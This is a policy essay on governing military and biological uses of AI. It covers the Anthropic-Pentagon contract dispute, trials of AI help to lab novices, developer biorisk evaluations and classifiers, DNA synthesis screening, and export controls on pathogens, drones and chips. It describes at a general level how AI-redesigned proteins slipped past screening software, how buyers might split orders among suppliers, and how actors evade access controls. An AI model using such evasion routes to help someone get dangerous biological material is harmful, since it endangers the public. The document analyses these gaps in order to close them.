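A promise to stay within the law may not protect much, and surveillance is the clearest example. A government can buy large amounts of personal data from brokers, but until recently it had too few analysts to read it all. AI removes that obstacle without any change in the law.

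Hegseth's main objection was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. There is a serious democratic argument for this objection, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An executive who is allowed to forbid autonomous weapons might later refuse to support an unpopular ally. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

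A supplier's refusal is a veto only if the customer has no other supplier. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is a good answer to Hegseth's objection about a veto, but accepting it means conceding most of the next objection, that a limit protects hardly anyone if the customer can escape it by changing suppliers. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours, and Google followed two months later.

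One company's refusal could still lead rivals to ask for better terms, as OpenAI may have done with its addition on surveillance. The appeals ruling makes that less likely. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Contracts also make poor public rules. Outsiders cannot check Google's terms, and OpenAI has published only extracts. The parties can change a contract by agreement, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. That change added protection, but a later one could remove protection without any announcement. The Americans a surveillance clause protects are not parties to the contract, so they usually could not sue to enforce it.

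Supplier terms place almost no limit on the use of open-weight models. The developer may attach a licence, but it cannot see who runs a copy and has no service to withdraw. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms forbade military use. The threat of a lawsuit might lead an American contractor to obey such a licence, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign army.

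### Limits that Congress could write

Congress could set the same limits for every supplier. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (April 2026), Congress was "far from passing" rules on military AI, and contracts would remain open to loopholes without them. The weapons proposal furthest along is the Senate committee's version of the annual defense bill, which requires human supervision. That requirement would still have to survive negotiations with the House, whose version is looser.

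The closest precedent on surveillance is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The bill does not mention AI. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

If Congress banned a use of AI by statute, the ban would address Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, and the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers. The "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth wants in every contract would not permit the banned use.

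## Which measures are aimed at AI in biology?

The measures aimed at AI in biology mostly apply to the people whose products an attacker would need. AI developers block dangerous questions and limit who may use their strongest models. DNA suppliers screen orders, and governments refuse to fund some experiments. On 5 November 2026, the United States announced that federally funded scientists will have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The US, the EU and the UK do not yet require suppliers to screen every order.

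### A coach for novices, a design tool for experts

AI could help a biological attacker in two ways. A general-purpose model can explain a procedure to a novice and suggest what to try next when something goes wrong. If this works, the likely result is a known pathogen. A biological AI tool helps someone who already has laboratory skills by proposing proteins or genomes that they could not have designed by hand. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe the virus as the first organism not seen in nature to be created with the technology.

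| | General-purpose model coaching a novice | Biological AI tool extending an expert |
|---|---|---|
| What the user lacks | Knowledge and laboratory experience | The ability to design something new |
| What the user types | Questions in plain language | A sequence, a shape or a desired property |
| Who controls the model | Usually a large company, on its own servers | Often nobody, once the weights are public |
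| Where a rule can act | At the company, then at the DNA supplier | On training data and release, then at the DNA supplier |

A company that runs a chatbot can see a question and refuse to answer it. A protein design tool usually receives a shape or a sequence with no explanation of its purpose, and a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might enter the same one. If the tool's weights are open, people can use it without going through a company.

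The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that this is normal. It cites research that found a high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Of 375 tools in another survey, only 3% had any safeguards. These figures describe what skilled users might do with the tools and don't show that anyone has used one to cause harm.

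### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on coaching comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 had access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

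Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to show that AI has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

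Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

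*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the participants' conversations and notebooks for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, attributes much of the poor result to the models. Many people had taken the result as proof that hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", protects the public from chatbots. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often because a model had given them bad advice. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked.

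On that count, 41% of the people with a workable plan carried it out, instead of 21%. The higher figure may overstate how well novices do in general, since those who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful workers. But it weakens the argument that novices lack the manual skill to succeed, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. In October, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) had warned against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

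AI helps novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background on written questions and 47 with scientific and programming experience on longer computer tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The sample was small, and a good score on virology questions does not show that someone could grow a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two papers are consistent, since advice is all the help a person needs on a computer task but only part of what they need in the laboratory.

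### Developers' tests of their own models

Anthropic sets two thresholds for the danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. A single general-purpose model may eventually pose both dangers.

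In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its frontier model without safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks about acquiring a virus | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.22 |
| Designing DNA that would assemble correctly and pass screening | All criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | Concern begins at 10 of 10 |
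| Predicting what RNA sequences do | Above the 90th percentile | 57 human specialists |

The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, and calls the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "not negligible". It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Biology experts who tried to plan an attack with the model's help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. It rarely produced new ideas, and its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them. It also made mistakes that only someone who knew the subject would catch, which protects the public from novices more than from experts.

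In another exercise, five PhD biologists worked with AI specialists on a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the AI model. The task was defensive and limited to 16 hours, but the results suggest that the gap between a good biologist and a specialist is closing.

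MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, objects that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on tests that people have to run and judge. Anthropic itself wrote in June that the decision on an earlier model, Mythos 5, was "much less clear" than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

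OpenAI has reached similar conclusions with its own scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* treats all three models in that family as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* gives the same rating to a model for life scientists and places it below "Critical", the top level. No outsider has to approve these ratings. But both companies have rated their own products as dangerous enough to need burdensome restrictions, which is more persuasive than a finding that the products were harmless.

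### Refusals and classifiers

Developers have their first chance to stop a novice when the novice asks a model a question. They train the model to refuse some requests and use classifiers to catch others. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The company then rewrote the rules its classifier learns from, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. The August update cut the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85%, mostly by letting through questions about symptoms, test results and school biology. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably innocent, as a safety margin.

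Some margin is unavoidable because attackers are so rare. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology in one day and ten of them intend harm. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of innocent questions will frustrate about 10,000 people, and if it catches 90% of the harmful ones, one attacker will still get an answer. That catch rate is realistic, since SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best models on its test refuse over 90% of high-risk requests.

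Classifiers stop casual misuse and make serious attempts slower and easier to notice. They are much weaker against users who disguise their purpose, and they don't work at all on open-weight models that people run on their own computers. In September Anthropic disclosed that since the previous December it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. According to Bettelheim and Owens, two involved gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of large research efforts linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", though it did not think they showed an imminent threat.

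### Vetted access and the cost to medicine

Medical researchers need much of the knowledge that classifiers block. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier that processes only the question cannot detect whether the person asking works for a vaccine company, so Anthropic reroutes everyone's questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

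Vetted access is meant to reduce the burden that model restrictions place on scientists. A scientist proves who they are and where they work, and then gets a model with looser restrictions. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, and its *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is setting up access to its strongest models with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. Other biologists have to use weaker models in the meantime.

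Whether the restrictions are justified depends on how much more the stronger model could help an attacker than the weaker one could. If a novice can get nearly the same advice from the fallback model or a downloaded one, the restrictions hinder medical research and do very little to prevent an attack. Anthropic believes that the difference is large, and that Fable 5 offers capabilities an attacker "could not find anywhere else". That may be true at launch, but the difference will shrink as rivals and open-weight models catch up. Delaying a drug project by a few months harms patients, but much less than a pandemic would, so strict limits on the newest models are defensible as long as developers verify scientists quickly and relax the limits when the advantage disappears.

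Vetting also favours people at well-known institutions. A principal investigator at a well-known university can easily document a purpose, while a small company or a laboratory in a poorer country may struggle to do so. Credentials also do not prove good intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The researchers in Anthropic's cases may also have had impressive credentials.

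### Training data and the lower compute threshold

Developers of biological AI tools can act before training by leaving dangerous material out of the data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, its model of genomes, by excluding viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As intended, the finished model performed poorly on these viruses, but this also makes it less useful to people studying them for good reasons.

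Leaving viral genomes out of a model's training data protects only until someone trains the model further on them. Evo 2's weights are public, and so are many viral genomes. Restricting access to data that laboratories have not yet produced or published would be a more lasting measure. Bettelheim and Owens report that a group of researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities is most worried about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Such data is expensive to collect, and laboratories could limit access to approved colleagues. Most other biological data would remain open.

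President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10^26 for other models. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, so the general threshold would have missed all of them. The order was revoked in January 2025, and American law has had no compute threshold for biological models since then.

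Evo 2 shows how the lower threshold would have worked. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 22 times the biological threshold but well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for general-purpose models. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, is almost exactly at the biological threshold of 10^23. Many protein design tools have only a few million parameters and are far below it. The order also had no specific provision for frontier language models that had learned biology from textbooks and scientific papers, because biological sequences are not their main training data.

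Biological models have mixed results on Heim and Koessler's two tests for a specialised compute threshold. Few enough developers train biological models above 10^23 FLOP for a regulator to supervise them. But compute is only loosely related to the danger, because a biological tool's abilities depend heavily on which organisms were in its training data. Evo 2, for example, is far above the threshold but was deliberately made to perform poorly on the viruses that matter most. The threshold would be a poor measure of risk, but it could still help a government identify which developers to ask about their data.

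### One DNA order, step by step

Whether the danger comes from a novice with a chatbot or an expert with a design tool, that person usually has to turn a sequence on a screen into physical DNA, which most laboratories buy from a supplier. Suppose a university researcher orders the DNA for an AI-designed protein that sticks to part of a virus.

1. The supplier checks the customer. It confirms the researcher's identity, the university and the delivery address.
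2. Screening software compares the ordered sequence with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA and ships it.
3. If something matches, a trained employee looks at the result. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match is often a false alarm.
4. If the concern remains, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and whether the university's safety officers know about the project.
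5. The supplier fills the order, or refuses it and reports the customer. Either way, it keeps a record.

This researcher's protein binds to a virus but is not part of one, so the order would probably pass the second step. Under ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, customers and anyone else who passes on a sequence of concern should also check that the next recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer.

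Screening hinders medical research much less than blocking a model does. Most orders match nothing and are not delayed, and a scientist who works on a dangerous pathogen already has the paperwork.

### What suppliers have let through

For a long time, suppliers screened orders voluntarily. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups began working to prevent misuse and later developed software that companies could use.

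A test at MIT showed that this guaranteed little. With the FBI's knowledge, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered lightly disguised pieces of a past pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had filled the order. No single piece was dangerous and the suppliers broke no law, but each of the 36 should at least have questioned the order. Good screening software was already available, so the test is better evidence of how carefully companies applied their checks than of what screening can achieve.

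AI adds a problem that more diligence would not solve. Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but a protein design tool can greatly change a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft team used open-source tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern in more than 70,000 ways. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Some screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The team privately told the programs' developers, most of whom issued a patch. After the patches, the software caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

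Nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% of proteins would have functioned. How the study handled the flaw may matter as much as the numbers, because defenders found it first and repaired it before publishing, as security researchers do with software.

A follow-up in June 2026 was also fairly encouraging. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four patched programs on redesigned proteins cut into short fragments, which give the software less to recognise. Two programs reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still wants methods that do not depend on resemblance to known sequences, because design tools are getting better at producing sequences that differ from them.

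One such idea is to mark designs at their source. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, which Google DeepMind has used to put hidden watermarks in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could then see that a design came from a tool with known safeguards and approve it more quickly. The supplier could infer nothing from a missing watermark, since natural proteins and the products of most open tools have none.

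### Screening law in the United States, the EU and the UK

The November policy replaces a 2024 American framework that relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory) only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

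NIST will test the suppliers with realistic trick orders, which directly addresses the MIT result. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that verified software has not authorised, except during limited offline use. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole university.

The largest gap is that companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Certified suppliers may well screen all their customers, because running two systems is inconvenient, but nothing requires it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, collects further objections from American specialists. Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought it vague about short pieces and about orders that a customer splits among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins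 pointed out that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and trick orders to check compliance. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June asking for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories). The manufacturers' support is more significant because they already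 pay for screening, while the AI companies would not bear the cost. A law would also stop less careful competitors from undercutting these manufacturers.

The EU has no screening requirement in force. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed one as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. That is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home would not have this incentive.

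A buyer needs only one supplier that fails to check, so high average standards can mislead. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for the funder Sentinel Bio, say they want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. If a buyer tries ten suppliers and each independently has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous order, the chance that at least one misses it is about 65%. Reporting would make this riskier for the buyer, because the suppliers that recognised the order would alert the authorities. Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to keep quiet about which suppliers are weakest.

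### Rules on risky research

Laboratory rules apply at the last step, when someone uses the DNA to make an organism. In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The policy exempts "purely computational" research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A group of federal agencies will monitor AI in biology instead.

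A federally funded scientist may use AI to design a more dangerous virus but may not use the grant to build it. Exempting computational work makes some sense because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a ban would be very hard to enforce and would restrict a lot of vaccine research. But a laboratory that the policy does not cover could use a published design to build the virus. The exemption relies on someone else, most likely a DNA supplier, to prevent that.

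European rules depend less on who funds the research. Under EU law, laboratories that work with genetically modified microbes must assess the risk, contain the organisms and notify the authorities, and British law has similar requirements. In the UK, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must also tell the government. These rules make accidents less likely and give officials a list of places to inspect. An attacker working in secret would ignore them, but a legitimate laboratory that follows them is harder to misuse.

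### The weapon and the means

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 and binding on almost every state, already prohibits biological weapons made with AI. States may not develop, produce, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". This wording covers viruses designed with AI tools as well as natural ones. The drafters defined the ban by purpose and attached no list of pathogens, so it has not gone out of date.

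The same definition explains why the convention places so few restrictions on the tools that could be used to make a weapon. DNA synthesisers, protein design tools, chatbots and almost all laboratory techniques have peaceful uses, and the convention even encourages states to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It bans weapons and delivery equipment, but a file containing a design is neither. A state would breach its duty not to assist if it knowingly gave another state such a file for a weapon, but a university could publish the same file for vaccine research without breaching that duty.

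The convention binds individuals only through national law. Each member must take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, and since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to have laws against terrorists acquiring them. In the United States and Britain, developing a biological weapon can bring life imprisonment. Neither the convention nor the Security Council requires governments to make DNA suppliers screen their orders or AI companies test their models. Each country decides that for itself, and the convention has no inspectors to check whether a country's measures are enough.

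## What can export controls stop?

Governments can restrict exports even when they cannot agree on a treaty. Under an export control, a company needs a licence to send a listed item abroad, and officials can refuse to grant one. The buyer's government does not have to consent, so export controls can work against a country that would never sign a treaty. They work only while the item is hard to make and the countries that make it act together.

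| Item | What is scarce | Who can supply it | What the main control measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Practical skill and some pathogen samples, more than equipment | Laboratories and manufacturers in dozens of countries | Named pathogens and the size or performance of machines |
| Drones | Large aircraft and the best sensors, but not small-drone parts | Several rival exporters, with China making most cheap parts | Range, payload and flying time |
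| AI chips | The fastest chips and the machines that make them | A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | Processing performance |
| AI models | The best closed models, until rivals catch up | A few American companies | Training compute, in a US rule that never took effect |

### Pathogens, fermenters and DNA machines

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help anyone make biological weapons, and many supplier countries use the Australia Group to decide how that ban applies to trade. Australia convened the group in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients from Western companies. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Members keep common lists of goods to control, but each decides on its own export licences.

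The lists cover dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, along with genetic material that gives pathogens their harmful traits. They also cover equipment for growing and processing microbes in quantity, such as fermenters that hold 20 litres or more.

The equipment list covers only automated DNA synthesisers designed to make a continuous strand of more than 1,500 letters in a single run, with an error rate below 5%. Many benchtop machines make much shorter pieces, which a scientist then has to join. These machines can fall outside the list even though the new American purchasing rules, which start at 50 letters, would require them to screen their jobs.

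In 2021 members added software, but only software that is designed for the listed synthesisers and can turn sequence data into working genetic elements. A protein design tool that runs on an ordinary computer does not fit that description. If its developer has published the weights, the usual exemption for public information would probably apply anyway.

In January 2025, the United States restricted exports of certain advanced cell-sorting and protein-analysis instruments. These machines produce large, detailed datasets, and officials worried that developers could use them to train biological AI tools. Restricting the instruments makes more sense than trying to license the tools, which people can download.

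Iraq provides some of the best evidence on whether such controls delay anyone. In the 1980s its weapons programme legally bought anthrax and other strains from an American culture collection, because the group did not yet control biological items. Later in the decade it tried to buy three large fermenters from a Swiss company, which could not get an export licence. The programme took smaller ones from a veterinary vaccine plant and went on to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. The refusal reduced Iraq's capacity and perhaps delayed its work. It might not have hindered an individual who needed only small quantities. Export controls don't apply to someone who buys everything domestically, so screening by DNA suppliers matters more against that kind of attacker.

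### Drones, by range and payload

Two other groups of suppliers deal with drones. Seven Western governments set up the first, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It treats a large drone as a kind of missile. Members have a strong presumption against exporting any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, numbers the founders chose with nuclear warheads in mind. Drones with the same range but a smaller payload are in a second category, where officials decide case by case. This category includes the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia fires at Ukrainian cities.

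The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, has one list for military goods and another for civilian goods with military uses. The military list includes any drone specially designed or modified for military use, and software specially designed for military purposes. The civilian list covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can cope with gusts of 25 knots. Many camera quadcopters stay below these limits.

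No entry in the Wassenaar or MTCR lists depends on whether a drone selects its own targets. Both use "autonomous" to describe how the aircraft flies. The Wassenaar military list mentions "autonomous programmable vehicles", but treats them the same as remotely piloted ones. The MTCR has an entry on drones that can spray more than 20 litres of liquid, and so could spread a chemical or biological agent. It covers drones with autonomous flight control, but also drones that a person flies beyond visual range.

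A loitering munition needs a licence because it is a weapon, and the same rules apply whether or not an operator confirms every strike. Officials can still consider autonomy when they decide whether to grant the licence. The definition that governments agreed in Geneva in September would give them wording for a separate entry, but both groups work by consensus, so Russia, as a member of both, could block it.

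American policy has moved towards selling more drones. For years Washington applied the MTCR strictly and refused to sell armed drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which bought them from China, a non-member, instead. In 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department began to review large military drones much as it reviews crewed fighter aircraft. Neither change was about autonomy. Officials wanted to win back customers, and they had a good argument, because the refusals had not stopped those governments from getting armed drones.

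Controls on single components have had mixed effects. Canada stopped selling Turkey the camera turrets for its Bayraktar TB2 drone in October 2020, after Azerbaijan used the drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. Within weeks, the Turkish company Aselsan was testing its own turret on the drone. Aselsan had already been working on one, so the ban probably sped up the development of a substitute.

Israel's Harpy is a closer precedent because it chooses its own targets. Israel sold the weapon to China in the 1990s. When China sent parts back for maintenance about a decade later, the United States objected to what it regarded as an upgrade, and Israel tightened its export rules. China has since displayed a loitering munition that closely resembles the Harpy. The American objection came too late to keep the design from China, though it may have kept China from getting some improvements.

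China is the country with real power over the supply of small drones because it makes most of the world's cheap motors, batteries and cameras. It restricted exports of some drones and parts in 2023 and 2024. Ukrainian manufacturers complained of shortages and higher prices, but they bought through intermediaries, made more parts themselves and kept increasing production.

### Chip rules from 2022 to the diffusion rule

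Advanced AI chips are a much better target because a handful of governments could cut off the supply. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling exports of advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Gupta and Reddie write that this first rule was meant to slow China's military modernisation, but it identified chips by their processing power and by how fast they exchange data with each other.

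Nvidia responded with chips for China that computed just as fast but had slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau stopped using connection speed as a test, so the controls covered those chips too. Another rule in December 2024 extended the restrictions on foreign-made products and chipmaking equipment.

The far more ambitious diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, with easy access for close allies, quotas for most other countries and refusal for rivals such as China. The Trump administration announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule (dates from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether worldwide quotas would have delayed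 anyone.

### The H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Under the revised policy, officials consider each proposed sale individually instead of presuming that they will refuse it.

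The main limit uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it does not qualify.

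The seller must also show that American customers will not have to wait, and it may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before the chips leave the country, and the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

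In July a Commerce official told Congress that chip exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping and had no plans to resume. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

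By then Beijing was limiting H200 imports more tightly than the export controls were. About 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026) that China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than depend on better American hardware. By refusing chips it could have, Beijing was betting that it could soon do without them.

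### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent them in another country. Until November 2026, American rules focused more on where chips went and who owned them than on who used them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

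That is the combined performance of about 760 H200s. At a realistic 40% of their top speed, they would need a little over a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's extra duties begin. A company with 10,000 H200s could do it in about a month. So for a while, American policy allowed a Chinese internet company to own more than ten times the computing power that it would soon need special permission to rent.

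The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

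Although the rule is about computing power, it has an exemption based on use. It leaves out commercial recommendation systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because the bureau thinks they pose less danger. Someone will have to check that a cluster rented for recommending videos is not also used to train a language model.

Congress may soon write much of this into law. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described four bills in November. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the tools to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The other three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill by 9 December, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it:

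- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports. Commerce would also have to certify that sales of lesser chips would not reduce American supply (WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026)).
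- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules.

Export controls on lithography machines may matter most in the long run. These machines are harder to smuggle than chips, which fit in a suitcase, because each one is the size of a bus and needs its manufacturer's engineers.

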